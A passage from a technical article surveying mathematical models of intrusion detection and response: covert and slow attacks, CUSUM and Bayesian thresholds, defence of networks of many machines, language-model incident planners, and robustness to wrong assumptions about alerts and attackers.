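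The table is a best case for the defender because all its delays assume that the defender knows the drift m, which CUSUM uses to calculate W. If the defender expects a drift of 1 but the attacker uses 0.1, W falls by 0.4 per unit of time on average even during the attack. The delay then rises from 605 to about 2,820, and the harm from 60 to 280.

### Floods from many homes

An attacker can also spread activity over many machines instead of over time. In *Fundamental scaling laws of covert DDoS attacks*, Ramtin, Nain and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who controls devices in n homes and uses them to flood a target. Each home's router reports how many packets it sent in the past minute, and an internet provider uses all n counts to decide whether an attack is under way.

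Covertness has a different definition here. Even for the best test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss must add up to nearly 1. A provider who ignored the counts and raised alarms at random would get a sum of 1, so the counts are then nearly useless.

The attack is covert if, as the number of homes n grows, the average attack traffic per home shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n and its variance is small enough. Total attack traffic can therefore grow in proportion to √n. If the average per home shrinks more slowly and its variance stays bounded, the provider can detect the attack by comparing average traffic with a threshold.

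The distribution that Ramtin and colleagues fitted to normal traffic has a mean of about 103 packets per second per home and a standard deviation of about 227. If homes vary independently, the total for 10,000 homes has a standard deviation of 22,700. A test of the total with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would detect a flood of half that size, about 11,000 packets per second, only 3 per cent of the time. With a million homes, the attacker could hide about 110,000 packets per second, which is ten times as much traffic among 100 times as many homes. A test that uses the whole distribution would catch smaller floods, but the amount it misses also grows with the square root of the number of homes.

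The tests used records from more than 5,000 home routers in March and April 2020, with added artificial attack traffic modelled on Mirai, malware that hijacks household devices. When every home took part, the sum of the error probabilities jumped from near 0 to near 1 close to the predicted intensity, even with 1,000 homes. When the attacker used only some of the homes, the jump came near the predicted point with a million homes.

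The theorem covers a single minute. If the minutes are independent, a provider who averages an hour of counts reduces the noise by a factor of nearly eight, and the traffic an attacker can hide falls by the same factor. Shared habits, such as evening video streaming, let an attacker hide more, because the traffic of many homes rises together and the noise no longer averages out.

### Stealing slowly from someone who is watching

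In the models above, the attacker picks one intensity and keeps it. *How to detect a salami slicer* (Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson, 2020) lets a thief change pace at any moment. "Salami slicing" means stealing in amounts too small to notice, such as fractions of a penny from many transactions.

An account holder sees a balance that fluctuates at random and may also be losing money to a thief. The thief, if there is one, is present from the start. At any time, the holder can pay a fixed amount M to shut out any thief for good. The thief maximizes the amount stolen, while the holder minimizes the losses plus the payment, and both discount the future at rate r. The game is not zero-sum, because the thief does not receive M.

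If M is no more than √π/(2√r), there is an equilibrium in which the holder pays as soon as the belief that a thief exists reaches

b = πM√r / (√π + 2M√r).

In one of their examples, r = 0.05 and M = 3. If money is measured in thousands of euros and time in months, the balance ordinarily changes by about €1,000 a month and shutting out the thief costs €3,000. The threshold is 0.68. The equilibrium formulas give the following amounts.

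| Holder's belief | Theft per month | Thief's expected future takings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | €980 | €8,900 |
| 0.1 | €730 | €6,100 |
| 0.3 | €550 | €4,000 |
| 0.5 | €410 | €2,200 |
| 0.68 | €250 | €0 |

The thief steals more slowly as the holder grows suspicious. Each extra euro stolen strengthens the holder's belief that a thief is present just enough to reduce the thief's later takings by one euro. Pausing weakens that belief, because the balance then does better than the holder would expect if a thief were stealing from it. Never stealing cannot be an equilibrium, because the holder would then learn nothing from a loss and a thief could steal freely.

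The simple threshold rule fails when the payment is higher. With M = 5, the formula would put the threshold at 0.88, where a thief steals €250 a month. Because there may be no thief, the expected theft is about €220 a month. Postponing the €5,000 payment for a month saves €250 at the 5 per cent discount rate, so the holder would rather wait.

Ekström and colleagues show that the holder must now randomise. In this example, the holder waits at beliefs below 0.85 and pays immediately at 0.87. In between, the holder pays at a random moment, at a rate that rises from about 14 per cent a month towards certainty. The thief keeps the expected theft at exactly €250 a month in this range, so the holder is indifferent between paying and waiting.

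Ekström and colleagues acknowledge that the model is stylised. In it, no new thief can arrive, the account can never run out, and the holder's only option is to pay M.

### A rival who may not exist

Attackers can be unsure about opponents too. Someone who has found a software flaw may suspect that another attacker has also found it and could use it first. This resembles De Angelis and Ekström's game, in which each player is unsure whether a competitor exists. The first player to stop takes a prize whose value changes at random, and if both stop at once they share it. Let p be the lower of the two players' probabilities that a rival exists, and let V be the value of the prize to a player certain of having no rival.

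Unless both players stop at once, each expects to gain (1 − p)V in equilibrium. A player whose own estimate is p can secure this much by ignoring the danger and acting as if alone. The more worried player is more likely to act early and expects to gain more than they could secure by ignoring the rival.

In one of their examples, claiming the prize costs K. Suppose the prize's value has no trend and the discount rate equals the variance of the value's percentage changes. Under their formulas, a player who is certain there is no rival should wait until the prize is worth 2K. If both players put the probability of a rival at 0.25, each draws a secret threshold at random between 2K/(1 + √0.25), or about 1.33K, and 2K. The threshold is random because a rival who could predict it could act just before the value reached it.

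In this game, if a rival exists, there is a 0.8 probability that it has acted by the time the prize reaches 1.6K. If nobody has acted by then, the probability that a rival exists has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.06, so the player can wait longer.

*The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (2022) suggests (1 − p)V as a rule of thumb whenever the possible rival can only stop, but notes that nobody has proved it in general. *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation* (2024) changes the prize so that the player who comes second can still win something.

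### More sensors and less noise

A defender can make hiding harder by combining measurements. In *Are Covert DDoS Attacks Facing Multi-Feature Detectors Feasible?*, Ramtin, Towsley and colleagues consider a provider that measures several features of each home's traffic, such as packets and bytes sent and received. The square-root law still holds, but the attacker must satisfy it for every feature. If the attack's average effect on even one feature shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, while its variance stays bounded, the provider can detect the attack from that feature alone. Simulated attacks on traffic from more than 2,000 homes showed the predicted jump in the error probabilities.

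In the CUSUM model, the divergences of independent sensors add up. Using four equally good sensors has the same effect as doubling the drift, which halves the greatest possible harm from 77 to 38. Accepting four times as many false alarms would also halve it.

A second sensor can also help by reducing the noise. Hammar found that alerts closely follow the number of clients, so a defender who counts clients can subtract the alerts they would normally cause. If the correlation between clients and alerts is 0.9, the remaining noise has 44 per cent of its original standard deviation, and the greatest possible harm falls to about 33. This method fails if the attacker can fake the client count.

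### Random checks

Random inspections do not depend on the signal. Suppose the defender keeps CUSUM but also inspects the system at random moments, on average once every 1,000 units of time, and each inspection finds any intruder present. Solving the equation for W with this extra chance of discovery gives the following results.

| Drift | Harm with CUSUM alone | Mean stay with random checks | Harm with random checks |
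|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 422 | 42 |
| 0.03 | 77 | 826 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 56 | 942 | 9 |

Random checks hurt slow attackers most. The most harmful drift rises from 0.033 to about 0.11, where the harm is 42.

However, the checks may not be the best use of the defender's time. Without an intruder, this defender investigates about 11 times per 10,000 units of time, ten times for checks and once for a false alarm. Lowering the CUSUM threshold instead, until it causes 11 false alarms in the same period, would limit the harm to about 23. Alarms prompt investigations when the evidence of an intruder is strongest, while random checks happen regardless of it.

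This comparison again assumes the defender knows the drift. If the defender does not, random checks still limit an intruder's average stay to 1,000 units of time, however badly the defender has tuned CUSUM.

### What slow attacks cannot do

Some attacks fail if they are too slow. *Fundamental Limits of Volume-based Network DoS Attacks*, by Fu and Modiano, studies the lowest rate of attack traffic that can block a service's users. Below that rate, staying hidden for longer does not help. In the homes example, an attacker with a million homes can hide about 110,000 packets per second. If overwhelming the target takes twice that rate, the attacker needs four million homes to remain equally hard to detect.

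A thief can steal as slowly as necessary, but needs time. If the defender rebuilds a server every 100 units of time, the thief has to break in again after each rebuild. A thief with a drift of 0.03 can then take at most 3 units per break-in instead of 77, and each new break-in gives the defender another chance to notice.

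## Does the threshold rule survive in a network of many machines?

In a network of many machines, a defender who can rebuild servers has to decide which ones to rebuild as well as when. A single probability of an intrusion is not enough to decide both.

Two servers have four possible states: both clean, only the first compromised, only the second compromised, or both compromised. The belief is now a probability for each state. The four probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers describe it. Each additional machine doubles the number of states, so the belief for K machines consists of 2ᴷ − 1 numbers, which is 255 for eight machines and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64.

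### From a threshold to a curve

Intruders spread between machines, so the risk to one machine depends on whether its neighbours are compromised. In the model used by Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, each compromised neighbour adds 0.2 to the probability that a clean machine is compromised in the next step.

Suppose a defender has two servers and is deciding whether to rebuild the first, and rebuilding costs 1 unit. If an intruder is on the first server and the defender does nothing, the intruder does 2 units of damage there. If the second server is still clean, the intruder also has a 0.2 probability of spreading to it and doing 10 units of damage there. This example ignores everything that happens later.

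Write b₁ and b₂ for the probabilities that the first and second servers are compromised. If the two events are independent, the first server is compromised and the second clean with probability b₁(1 − b₂). Rebuilding then saves 2b₁ + 0.2 × 10 × b₁(1 − b₂) on average, so the defender should rebuild when

b₁ ≥ 1/(4 − 2b₂).

| Probability that the second server is compromised | Rebuild the first server at a belief of |
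|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The threshold for the first server is now a curve that rises with b₂, because rebuilding the first server cannot protect a second one that is already compromised.

Without independence, the decision to rebuild the first server depends on the probabilities of all four states, which b₁ and b₂ alone don't determine. Suppose b₁ is 0.4 and b₂ is 0.5. If the compromises are independent, rebuilding the first server saves 1.2 on average and is worth its cost. But if intruders always enter through the second server, the first is never compromised alone. Rebuilding it then saves only 0.8 on average, so the defender should wait.

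### Splitting the network into separate machines

Some networks split into parts that a defender can treat separately. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) studies a network of 64 machines. The attacker scans machines, guesses passwords and exploits software flaws. The defender can move a machine to another network zone, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down, or revoke access to it.

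Each machine may be undiscovered, discovered, or compromised by the attacker. It may also be in any of six zones, counting shutdown and traffic redirection as zones. This gives 18 possible states per machine and 18⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁸⁰, for the network of 64 machines.

The machines form *workflows*, groups that provide a service together, such as a load balancer that passes requests to a web server, which in turn uses a database. The main theorem has three parts:

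- **Workflows.** The game splits into a separate game for each workflow.
- **Machines.** Each workflow's game splits into a game for each machine, and the best responses in these small games combine into a best response in the full game.
- **Curves.** If the alerts satisfy TP2, a curve divides the defender's beliefs about a machine into a stopping region and a continuation region.

The first two parts require that each machine belong to only one workflow and that each workflow be tree-shaped. What happens to a machine, and which alerts it produces, may depend only on that machine and the actions against it. This excludes the spreading intruder in the two-server example. The attacker's policy must also treat machines separately, because if an attacker moved to the database only after taking the web server, alerts on the web server would be evidence about the database.

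A machine's usefulness still depends on other machines in its workflow. Hammar and Stadler handle this by counting a machine's uptime once for itself and once for each machine above it in the tree, so the database's uptime in the example counts three times. The total reward is then a sum of separate rewards, one for each machine. However, in the proof, they treat the database as useful even when the defender has shut down the web server above it. If clients can reach the database only through the web server, its usefulness depends on both machines, and the total can no longer be split into a separate reward for each machine.

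The third part separates the choice of response from its timing. In this model, every response removes the attacker and returns the machine to the same state, clean and undiscovered, so evidence about the attacker cannot favour one response over another. The best response depends only on the machine's zone and the costs, and value iteration finds it easily. The belief determines only when to use it. The best response would also depend on the belief if, for example, revoking access removed an intruder with a stolen password but not one with a backdoor.

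In practice, Hammar and Stadler replace the curve between the stopping and continuation regions with a straight line. The defender acts when

P(found) + θ₁ × P(compromised) > θ₂,

and learns the two numbers θ₁ and θ₂ by simulation. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.8, the defender acts if both probabilities are 0.3, since 0.9 is above 0.8. If they are 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 0.7 and the defender waits, although the attacker has found the machine with probability 0.6 in both cases.

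### How well the split works

Hammar and Stadler estimated the alert distributions from 10,000 steps of 30 seconds each in an emulation of the 64 machines. The distributions nearly satisfied TP2, since almost all of the 250 billion two-by-two comparisons per machine had the required sign.

The results are mainly learning curves. Against fixed opponents, the policies learned for separate machines performed nearly as well as a baseline that is given the opponent's moves in advance. Policies learned for the whole network at once, or for whole workflows, did not reach that level in the time allowed. Learning the threshold line was also much faster than training a neural network with PPO.

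When both sides learned, exploitability fell to a small value in the simulator and the emulation. A rule that shuts down a machine at any alert did worse as the attacker improved. These experiments used only three random seeds.

The test network does not fully meet the theorem's conditions. Hammar and Stadler treated it as a tree by ignoring redundant links, and its ten workflows share switches, internal gateways and an administration server. None of the shared machines has a listed vulnerability, so the sharing may have had little effect. But the emulated attackers also behave as the model assumes, and the test does not show how much the defender loses when intruders spread from machine to machine.

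### Thresholds for rebuilding and for adding machines

Running copies of a service on several machines offers another way to reduce the problem. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) studies a service that keeps working correctly as long as at most f of its machines are compromised or crashed. If up to k machines may be rebuilding at once, the service needs at least 2f + 1 + k machines, or four when f and k are both 1.

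The TOLERANCE system makes decisions at two levels. A controller on each machine decides when to rebuild that machine, and a central controller decides when to add another machine. Each controller has a fixed action and chooses only when to take it.

Rebuilding a machine costs 1, and leaving an intruder on it costs η per step, where η is at least 1. Unlike the final response in the earlier models, rebuilding does not end the service. Let W be the expected later saving from having rebuilt the machine. The defender should rebuild when

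ηb + W ≥ 1.

Hammar and Stadler prove that, under TP2 and mild conditions on the rates of attacks and crashes, the optimal policy for each machine has a threshold. They also allow for compulsory rebuilds at fixed intervals. Just before a rebuild, W is 0 because the machine is about to be clean anyway, and the threshold is 1/η, or 0.5 when η = 2. Earlier in the interval, an intruder could stay longer, so the threshold is lower or the same.

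The central controller adds up the machines' probabilities of being healthy and rounds down. It aims to use as few machines as possible while keeping the service available for a required share of the time. The best policy is a mixture of two threshold rules. For example, the controller might always add a machine when this total is 3 or less, never add one when it is 5 or more, and add one with some probability when it is 4. Always adding a machine at 4 might use more machines than necessary, and never adding one might miss the availability target, so the controller uses a probability that meets the target exactly.

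Thresholds also save computing time. With compulsory rebuilds every 25 steps, an exact method took over 12 hours to solve the problem for one machine. Searching only over thresholds took 14 minutes and found a policy with almost the same cost, 0.19 compared with 0.18.

Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on a cluster of 13 physical machines against ten types of intrusion. They compared it with two policies common in existing systems. One rebuilds machines at fixed intervals, and the other does the same but also adds a machine when alerts reach twice their average. The table gives the results for a service that starts with three machines, where each step is one minute.

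| Compulsory rebuild every | Policy | Service available | Steps from intrusion to rebuild | Steps with a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| 15 steps | Fixed intervals | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| 15 steps | Fixed intervals, adding machines | 95% | 5.4 | 5% |
| 25 steps | TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| 25 steps | Fixed intervals | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| 25 steps | Fixed intervals, adding machines | 94% | 6.6 | 3% |

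TOLERANCE removes intruders four to six times as fast as rebuilding at fixed intervals does, rather than the ten times suggested by the paper's phrase "an order of magnitude". It also rebuilds more often, but this explains only a small part of the gain. A fixed schedule with as many rebuilds would rebuild about every 11 steps, and an intruder would still stay about five steps on average. The gain in availability is small when the fixed intervals are short, and it nearly disappears with nine machines, where all three policies reach 99 or 100 per cent availability.

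The separate thresholds depend on intrusions being independent across machines. Hammar and Stadler justify this assumption by running different software on different machines, but in their test, three of the ten software versions had weak passwords for the same login service.

Suppose four machines are each compromised with probability 0.05 and the service tolerates one failure. The probability that two or more machines are compromised is 1.4 per cent if the intrusions are independent, but 5 per cent if one flaw exposes all four together. The expected number of healthy machines is 3.8 either way, so the central controller cannot distinguish the two cases.

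An attacker could also set off false alerts to force needless rebuilds. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge this weakness, and Hammar later modeled both levels as games in his thesis.

### Grouping beliefs and looking ahead

When machines affect each other, a defender can approximate the full belief instead of splitting it. Hammar and colleagues do this for a defender who chooses at every step which of K machines to rebuild. The method sets the action and its timing together, and the resulting policy need not have a threshold.

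The method has three parts:

1. A *particle filter* estimates the belief. It simulates many possible histories of the network, favours those that fit the alerts, and counts how often each state occurs among them.
2. *Aggregation* replaces the infinitely many possible beliefs with a finite set, and dynamic programming finds the best policy for that set.
3. *Rollout* improves this policy during operation. At each step, the defender simulates the possible responses a step or two ahead, follows the existing policy after that, and chooses the response with the lowest average cost.

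The set of beliefs has to be very coarse, because eight machines have 256 possible joint states, and rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.1 would leave about 4 × 10¹⁷ beliefs. Hammar and colleagues round to multiples of 0.5, which leaves 32,896. In each of these beliefs, the defender is either certain of one state or split evenly between two.

Grouping the machines first makes the set even smaller. For example, the defender can record only whether each zone contains at least one compromised machine. With four machines in two zones, this grouping raised the cost by less than 6 per cent compared with tracking each machine.

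The error in the calculated cost is at most ε/(1 − α), where ε is the largest difference in the true optimal cost between beliefs in the same group, and α is the discount factor. With α = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, so it is useful only if beliefs in the same group have nearly equal optimal costs.

In the main test, real attacks ran against eight machines, and alert data came from 24,386 steps of 30 seconds. Lower costs are better.

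| Policy | Cost in a stable network | Cost when background activity changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild every five steps | 168 | 168 |
| Aggregation alone | 106 | 114 |
| Aggregation and rollout | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 49.7 |

In the stable network, aggregation alone cut the cost by 62 compared with rebuilding every five steps, and looking ahead with rollout cut it by a further 86. Rollout took 19 of the 30 seconds available for each decision. PPO did as well on average in the stable network, but its cost varied far more between runs. After the change, rollout needed only a new model of the alerts and adapted in 19 seconds, while PPO needed more than half an hour of retraining.

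Hammar and colleagues also used CAGE-2, a simulated network with more than 10⁴⁷ states and 145 possible responses. Here the set of beliefs contained only those that put all probability on one grouped state, so the policy from aggregation alone treats the most likely state as the true one. Its cost was 15.2, compared with 13.2 after rollout and about 13 for the best earlier methods. Uncertainty about the state therefore seems to matter little in this benchmark, at least against the one attacker tested. The method assumes that the attacker's policy is fixed.

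### Protecting water tanks

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers that run industrial processes, so a wrong response to an intrusion can interrupt production. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) models a small plant in which three computers supervise two water tanks. The attacker has to find, scan and break into a computer and learn how it controls the tanks before tampering with a tank.

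Even this plant has 7,500 states. At each step, the defender can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. With these seven choices, the defender again decides both what to do and when to do it.

Le and Stadler estimate the belief with 500 simulated histories. They then use PPO to train a neural network that receives only the separate probabilities for each computer, each tank and the attacker's last action. This keeps the input small but discards how the states depend on each other, and that dependence changed the right decision in the two-server example.

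They compared the method with a threshold rule that resets a component when its expected damage in one step exceeds the cost of a reset. A corrupted tank costs 10 per step and a reset costs 3, so the rule resets a tank once the probability that it is corrupted exceeds 0.3. A computer costs 1.5 per step after a break-in and 3.5 per step once the attacker has learned to control the tanks. Resetting it costs 2, so a break-in alone never triggers a reset, even when the defender is certain of it.

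The neural network had lower costs than this rule against all three simulated attackers. This is weak evidence against thresholds in general, because the rule ignores damage after the current step, and a threshold that accounted for later damage would be lower.

For the emulation, Le and Stadler measured network traffic for 14 days and ran each learned policy for 20 episodes against each attacker. The costs were higher than in the simulator but close to those of a defender who sees the true state. Policies that used only the latest measurement or the latest four did worse, so the belief was useful even without a threshold. The tests left out safety rules for the plant, which would restrict when the defender may reset a process.

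### Language models as response planners

All these methods choose from a short list of responses, but real incidents can call for actions that nobody listed in advance. Two recent planners use language models to propose actions in words. They do this after an alarm has started the response, so they mainly decide what to do rather than when to start.

The first is from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), which describes a recovery by six yes-or-no questions: whether the defender has contained the attack, established its extent, saved the evidence, removed the attacker, closed the weakness and restored the service. The defender aims to reach yes on all six in as few actions as possible.

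Hammar and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. At each step, the planner looks up current information about the threat, and the model proposes three actions. The same model then simulates the rest of the recovery after each action, and the planner chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

They call an action *hallucinated* if it brings recovery no closer. If each proposal is hallucinated with probability 0.2, independently of the others, all three proposals are hallucinated in only 0.8 per cent of cases. They prove that the planner avoids hallucinated actions in the remaining cases if the model's predictions are accurate enough. If recovery takes at most six steps and each useful action saves one step, the predicted probabilities of the next state may differ from the true ones by a total of only about 0.012.

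On logs from 25 incidents in public datasets, the planner's recoveries took up to 22 per cent fewer actions than those of three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The measure ignores how long each action takes, so a plan with fewer but slower actions could score better than a faster plan with more actions.

A threshold returns in the second planner, from Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*. This planner also decides when a proposal is good enough to act on. It predicts the remaining recovery time after each proposed action and measures how well the predictions agree:

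consistency = exp( −β × variance of the predicted times ),

where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, predictions of 4, 5 and 6 steps have a consistency of 0.51, and predictions of 3, 5 and 10 have one of about 0.0002. If the consistency is above a threshold, the planner chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it tests that action on a replica of the network or asks an expert, adds the answer to the model's instructions and tries again. Recoveries were up to 30 per cent shorter than with larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

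Hammar and colleagues set the threshold from past cases in which the preferred action was hallucinated. With 99 such cases and a limit of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest consistency among them. A new hallucinated action from the same distribution then passes with probability at most 5 per cent.

This limit resembles the false-alarm rate in Wald's test, and it likewise does not cap the share of accepted actions that are hallucinated. Suppose half of the preferred actions are hallucinated, and 5 per cent of those pass, compared with 20 per cent of the useful ones. Of 1,000 proposals, the planner then accepts 25 hallucinated actions and 100 useful ones, so one in five accepted actions is hallucinated.

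## What if the defender's model of alerts or attackers is wrong?

In the last planner, the share of accepted actions that are hallucinated depends on how often the language model proposes such actions. The defender's belief likewise depends on how often intrusions start, a rate that Hammar and Stadler set by hand. The belief update also uses the alert distributions and the attacker's policy, and the defender's model of any of these can be wrong.

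### How often do intrusions start?

With p = 0.01 and 30-second steps, an intrusion starts after 50 minutes on average. At one intrusion a month, p would be 1/86,400, or about 0.0000116.

The table shows the belief after a run of suspicious observations in a network that starts clean. The second column continues the earlier example, and each of the other two changes one assumption.

| Suspicious observations in a row | p = 0.01, likelihood ratio 5 | One intrusion a month, ratio 5 | p = 0.01, ratio 2 |
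|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.9998 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If intrusions occur once a month, the defender's belief that one is under way is still below 1 per cent after four suspicious observations. The monthly rate is 864 times lower than p = 0.01, and each suspicious observation multiplies the odds of an intrusion by about 5, so the defender needs roughly four more observations to reach the same belief as at p = 0.01.

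Stefan Axelsson applied this *base-rate argument* to intrusion detection in 2000. When intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how far anyone can trust an alarm, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Suppose one intrusion a month lasts 22 steps, like the one in the 2021 emulation, and a detector flags all 22 steps but also 1 per cent of harmless steps. It flags about 864 harmless steps a month, so only 2.5 per cent of the flagged steps belong to an intrusion. For half of the flagged steps to belong to an intrusion, the detector could flag only one harmless step in about 3,900.

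Commercial monitoring has a similar imbalance. According to ASIS International, the security company CrowdStrike selects more than 14 million leads a day for further analysis and sends its customers more than 36,000 alerts a year, or about seven alerts per million leads. This ratio gives an idea of how much harmless activity a detector has to reject, but it is not an intrusion rate, since one alert may draw on many leads.

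A defender who assumes p = 0.01 on a network with one intrusion a month will greatly underestimate the share of its alarms that are false. Suppose a step looks suspicious with probability 5/6 during an intrusion and 1/6 otherwise, so a suspicious step has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a quiet one has a ratio of 1/5. The defender raises an alarm when its belief that an intrusion is under way reaches 0.89, and expects at most 11 in 100 alarms to be false. But in harmless traffic the belief reaches 0.89 about every ten hours. The defender therefore gets more than 70 false alarms for each real intrusion, and about 99 in 100 alarms are false.

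Assuming too low a rate does much less harm. During an intrusion, suspicious steps outnumber quiet ones by four after about six steps on average, so the defender can collect the extra evidence in only about three minutes.

The intrusion rate also affects the threshold. Under the 2022 rewards with a single response, a false alarm forfeits a month of service instead of 50 minutes when there is one intrusion a month. The upper limit on the threshold rises from 0.926 to 0.9999, while the lower limit falls slightly, from 0.111 to 0.100.

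### When alerts mean less than the defender thinks

The last column of the table shows the correct belief if each suspicious observation is only twice as likely during an intrusion, rather than five times. After four observations, a defender who assumes a ratio of 5 has a belief of 0.89 when it should be 0.24. An alarm at that point would be false about three times in four.

Overstating the likelihood ratio makes every observation count for too much, so the error grows with the amount of evidence. By contrast, a wrong value of p shifts the odds by roughly the same factor however many observations follow. If both assumptions are wrong, and the true values are one intrusion a month and a ratio of 2, the defender's belief after eight suspicious observations is 0.9998 when it should be 0.006.

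Client traffic can change the ratio from one hour to the next. Suppose a busy period doubles the share of harmless steps that look suspicious, from one in six to one in three. If the defender keeps using the old distributions, false alarms come about every 40 minutes instead of every ten hours. The 2023 emulation by Hammar and Stadler could not have shown this problem because the average arrival rate stayed at 20 new clients per step.

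### Detection without a prior

CUSUM does not use p, but it still needs the alert distributions. *Robust change detection* replaces each distribution with a range of possible ones and tunes the detector for the pair, one from each range, that is hardest to tell apart.

Suppose that steps are independent and that the defender knows only that at most one in three harmless steps looks suspicious, while at least two in three intrusion steps do. Detection is hardest when the rates are exactly one in three and two in three. For that case, CUSUM adds one unit to W for each suspicious step and subtracts one for each quiet step.

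In the hardest case, the defender needs a threshold of 12 units to keep false alarms at least a week apart on average. A defender who was sure of the easier case (one in six and five in six) would need only 6 units.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms, 1 in 6 harmless steps suspicious | The same, 1 in 3 suspicious | Delay, 5 in 6 intrusion steps suspicious | The same, 2 in 3 suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
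| 6 units | 10 days | 3 hours | 4.3 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 12 units | More than 400 years | 8.5 days | 8.8 minutes | 16.5 minutes |

The guarantee covers the whole range because replacing a suspicious step with a quiet one never raises W, at that step or any later one. Harmless traffic with fewer suspicious steps therefore causes no more false alarms, and an intrusion with more of them triggers the alarm no later. By Moustakides's theorem, no detector with the same time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay in the hardest case, so no such detector can guarantee a shorter delay over the whole range.

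In calm traffic, the higher threshold adds about four and a half minutes to the detection delay, but it keeps false alarms from rising to one every three hours when the network gets busy. For a defender with little data on past intrusions, this is a better starting point than a belief based on a guessed p. The guarantee fails if harmless bursts make suspicious steps cluster together, or if an attacker hides by keeping the share of suspicious steps below two in three. The threshold also does not reflect the drawbacks of responding.

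### When TP2 almost holds

The theorem about several responses requires every two-by-two TP2 comparison to be non-negative. Hammar and Stadler checked this in 2023 on smooth curves fitted to their measurements, with alert counts from 1 to 9,000. They report about 72 million two-by-two comparisons, "almost all non-negative", and conclude that the assumption is reasonable. (Two distributions over 9,000 counts give only about 40 million comparisons, so one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a longer list of counts.)

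The share of comparisons that pass is a poor measure of how close TP2 is to holding. Most of the probability lies at counts up to 1,000, but only about 1.2 per cent of the 40 million comparisons are between two counts in that range. Almost all comparisons could therefore pass even if every comparison between these common counts failed. Normal operation produced few measurements at higher counts, so whether comparisons pass there depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves.

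In a two-state model, a defender who acts on their belief can reorder the alert counts. The failures matter when the defender instead applies a threshold to the alert count itself, or when the model has several attack stages.

If the alert distributions nearly satisfy TP2, the defender can still claim that a policy is nearly optimal. Suppose that moving a share ε of the probability in each alert distribution would make TP2 hold exactly. Over T steps, the real alerts and those of the corrected model can then differ with probability at most Tε, so the expected reward of any policy differs between the two by at most Tε times the range of possible total rewards. In the real network, the best policy for the corrected model falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice that amount. With ε = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the shortfall is at most 2 per cent of the range. To use this argument, Hammar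 and Stadler would have to report ε instead of the number of comparisons.

### Learning about an unknown attacker

No real defender knows the attacker's policy. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) let the defender learn about both that policy and the network during operation. They give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the ransomware Petya, so many organisations responded as they would to an extortion attempt. Its real purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

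The hidden state in this game is the number of compromised servers, up to 64. Each successful attack adds one, and the defender can recover all the servers at once, which briefly interrupts service. With a single server, both sides again have best responses that depend on whether the defender's belief that the server is compromised crosses a threshold. With more servers, computing an equilibrium soon becomes impractical.

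The method, *conjectural online learning*, starts with a set of *conjectures*, which are possible descriptions of the network or the attacker. One might be that the attacker plans two steps ahead, another that 12 clients are connected. At each step, the defender:

1. Multiplies the probability of each conjecture by the probability it gave to the latest alerts, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to models instead of intrusions.
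2. Draws a conjecture at random according to these probabilities and treats it as true.
3. Works out what the attacker would do under that conjecture and updates the belief accordingly.
4. Plans a few steps ahead by rollout, starting from a simple fixed policy.

The attacker learns about the network in the same way. The attacker is also assumed to know the defender's conjectures.

Hammar and colleagues prove that planning ahead never does worse than the fixed policy if the conjecture is true. They also prove that its gap to the best possible policy is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the fixed policy's gap, where γ is the discount factor and ℓ is the number of steps planned ahead. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier falls below 1 only when ℓ is at least 528. Computing time grows exponentially with ℓ, so the bound isn't useful at that discount factor.

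### Where the conjectures settle

The defender's conjectures may not include the true model. In one experiment, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success probabilities from 0 to 0.8, so no amount of evidence could lead it to the true value. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the network stops changing and some technical conditions hold, the defender's probability concentrates on the conjectures that fit best. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of observations and the one a conjecture predicts, averaged over the beliefs that occur during play.

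If play settles down, it does so in a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, which has three properties:

- Each player's policy is the best one given its conjectures and how far ahead it can plan.
- Each player gives weight only to the conjectures that best fit what it observes when both use these policies.
- The long-run frequencies of the defender's beliefs no longer change.

Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, both players may be wrong about the game without seeing anything that would change their minds. For example, a defender who recovers the servers at every step never sees how an undisturbed intruder behaves, so the defender may keep recovering them because of a false belief about intruders. If the players' conjectures predict their observations perfectly and both players can plan without limit, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Hammar and colleagues also construct an example in which play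 never settles.

### How well the conjectures adapt

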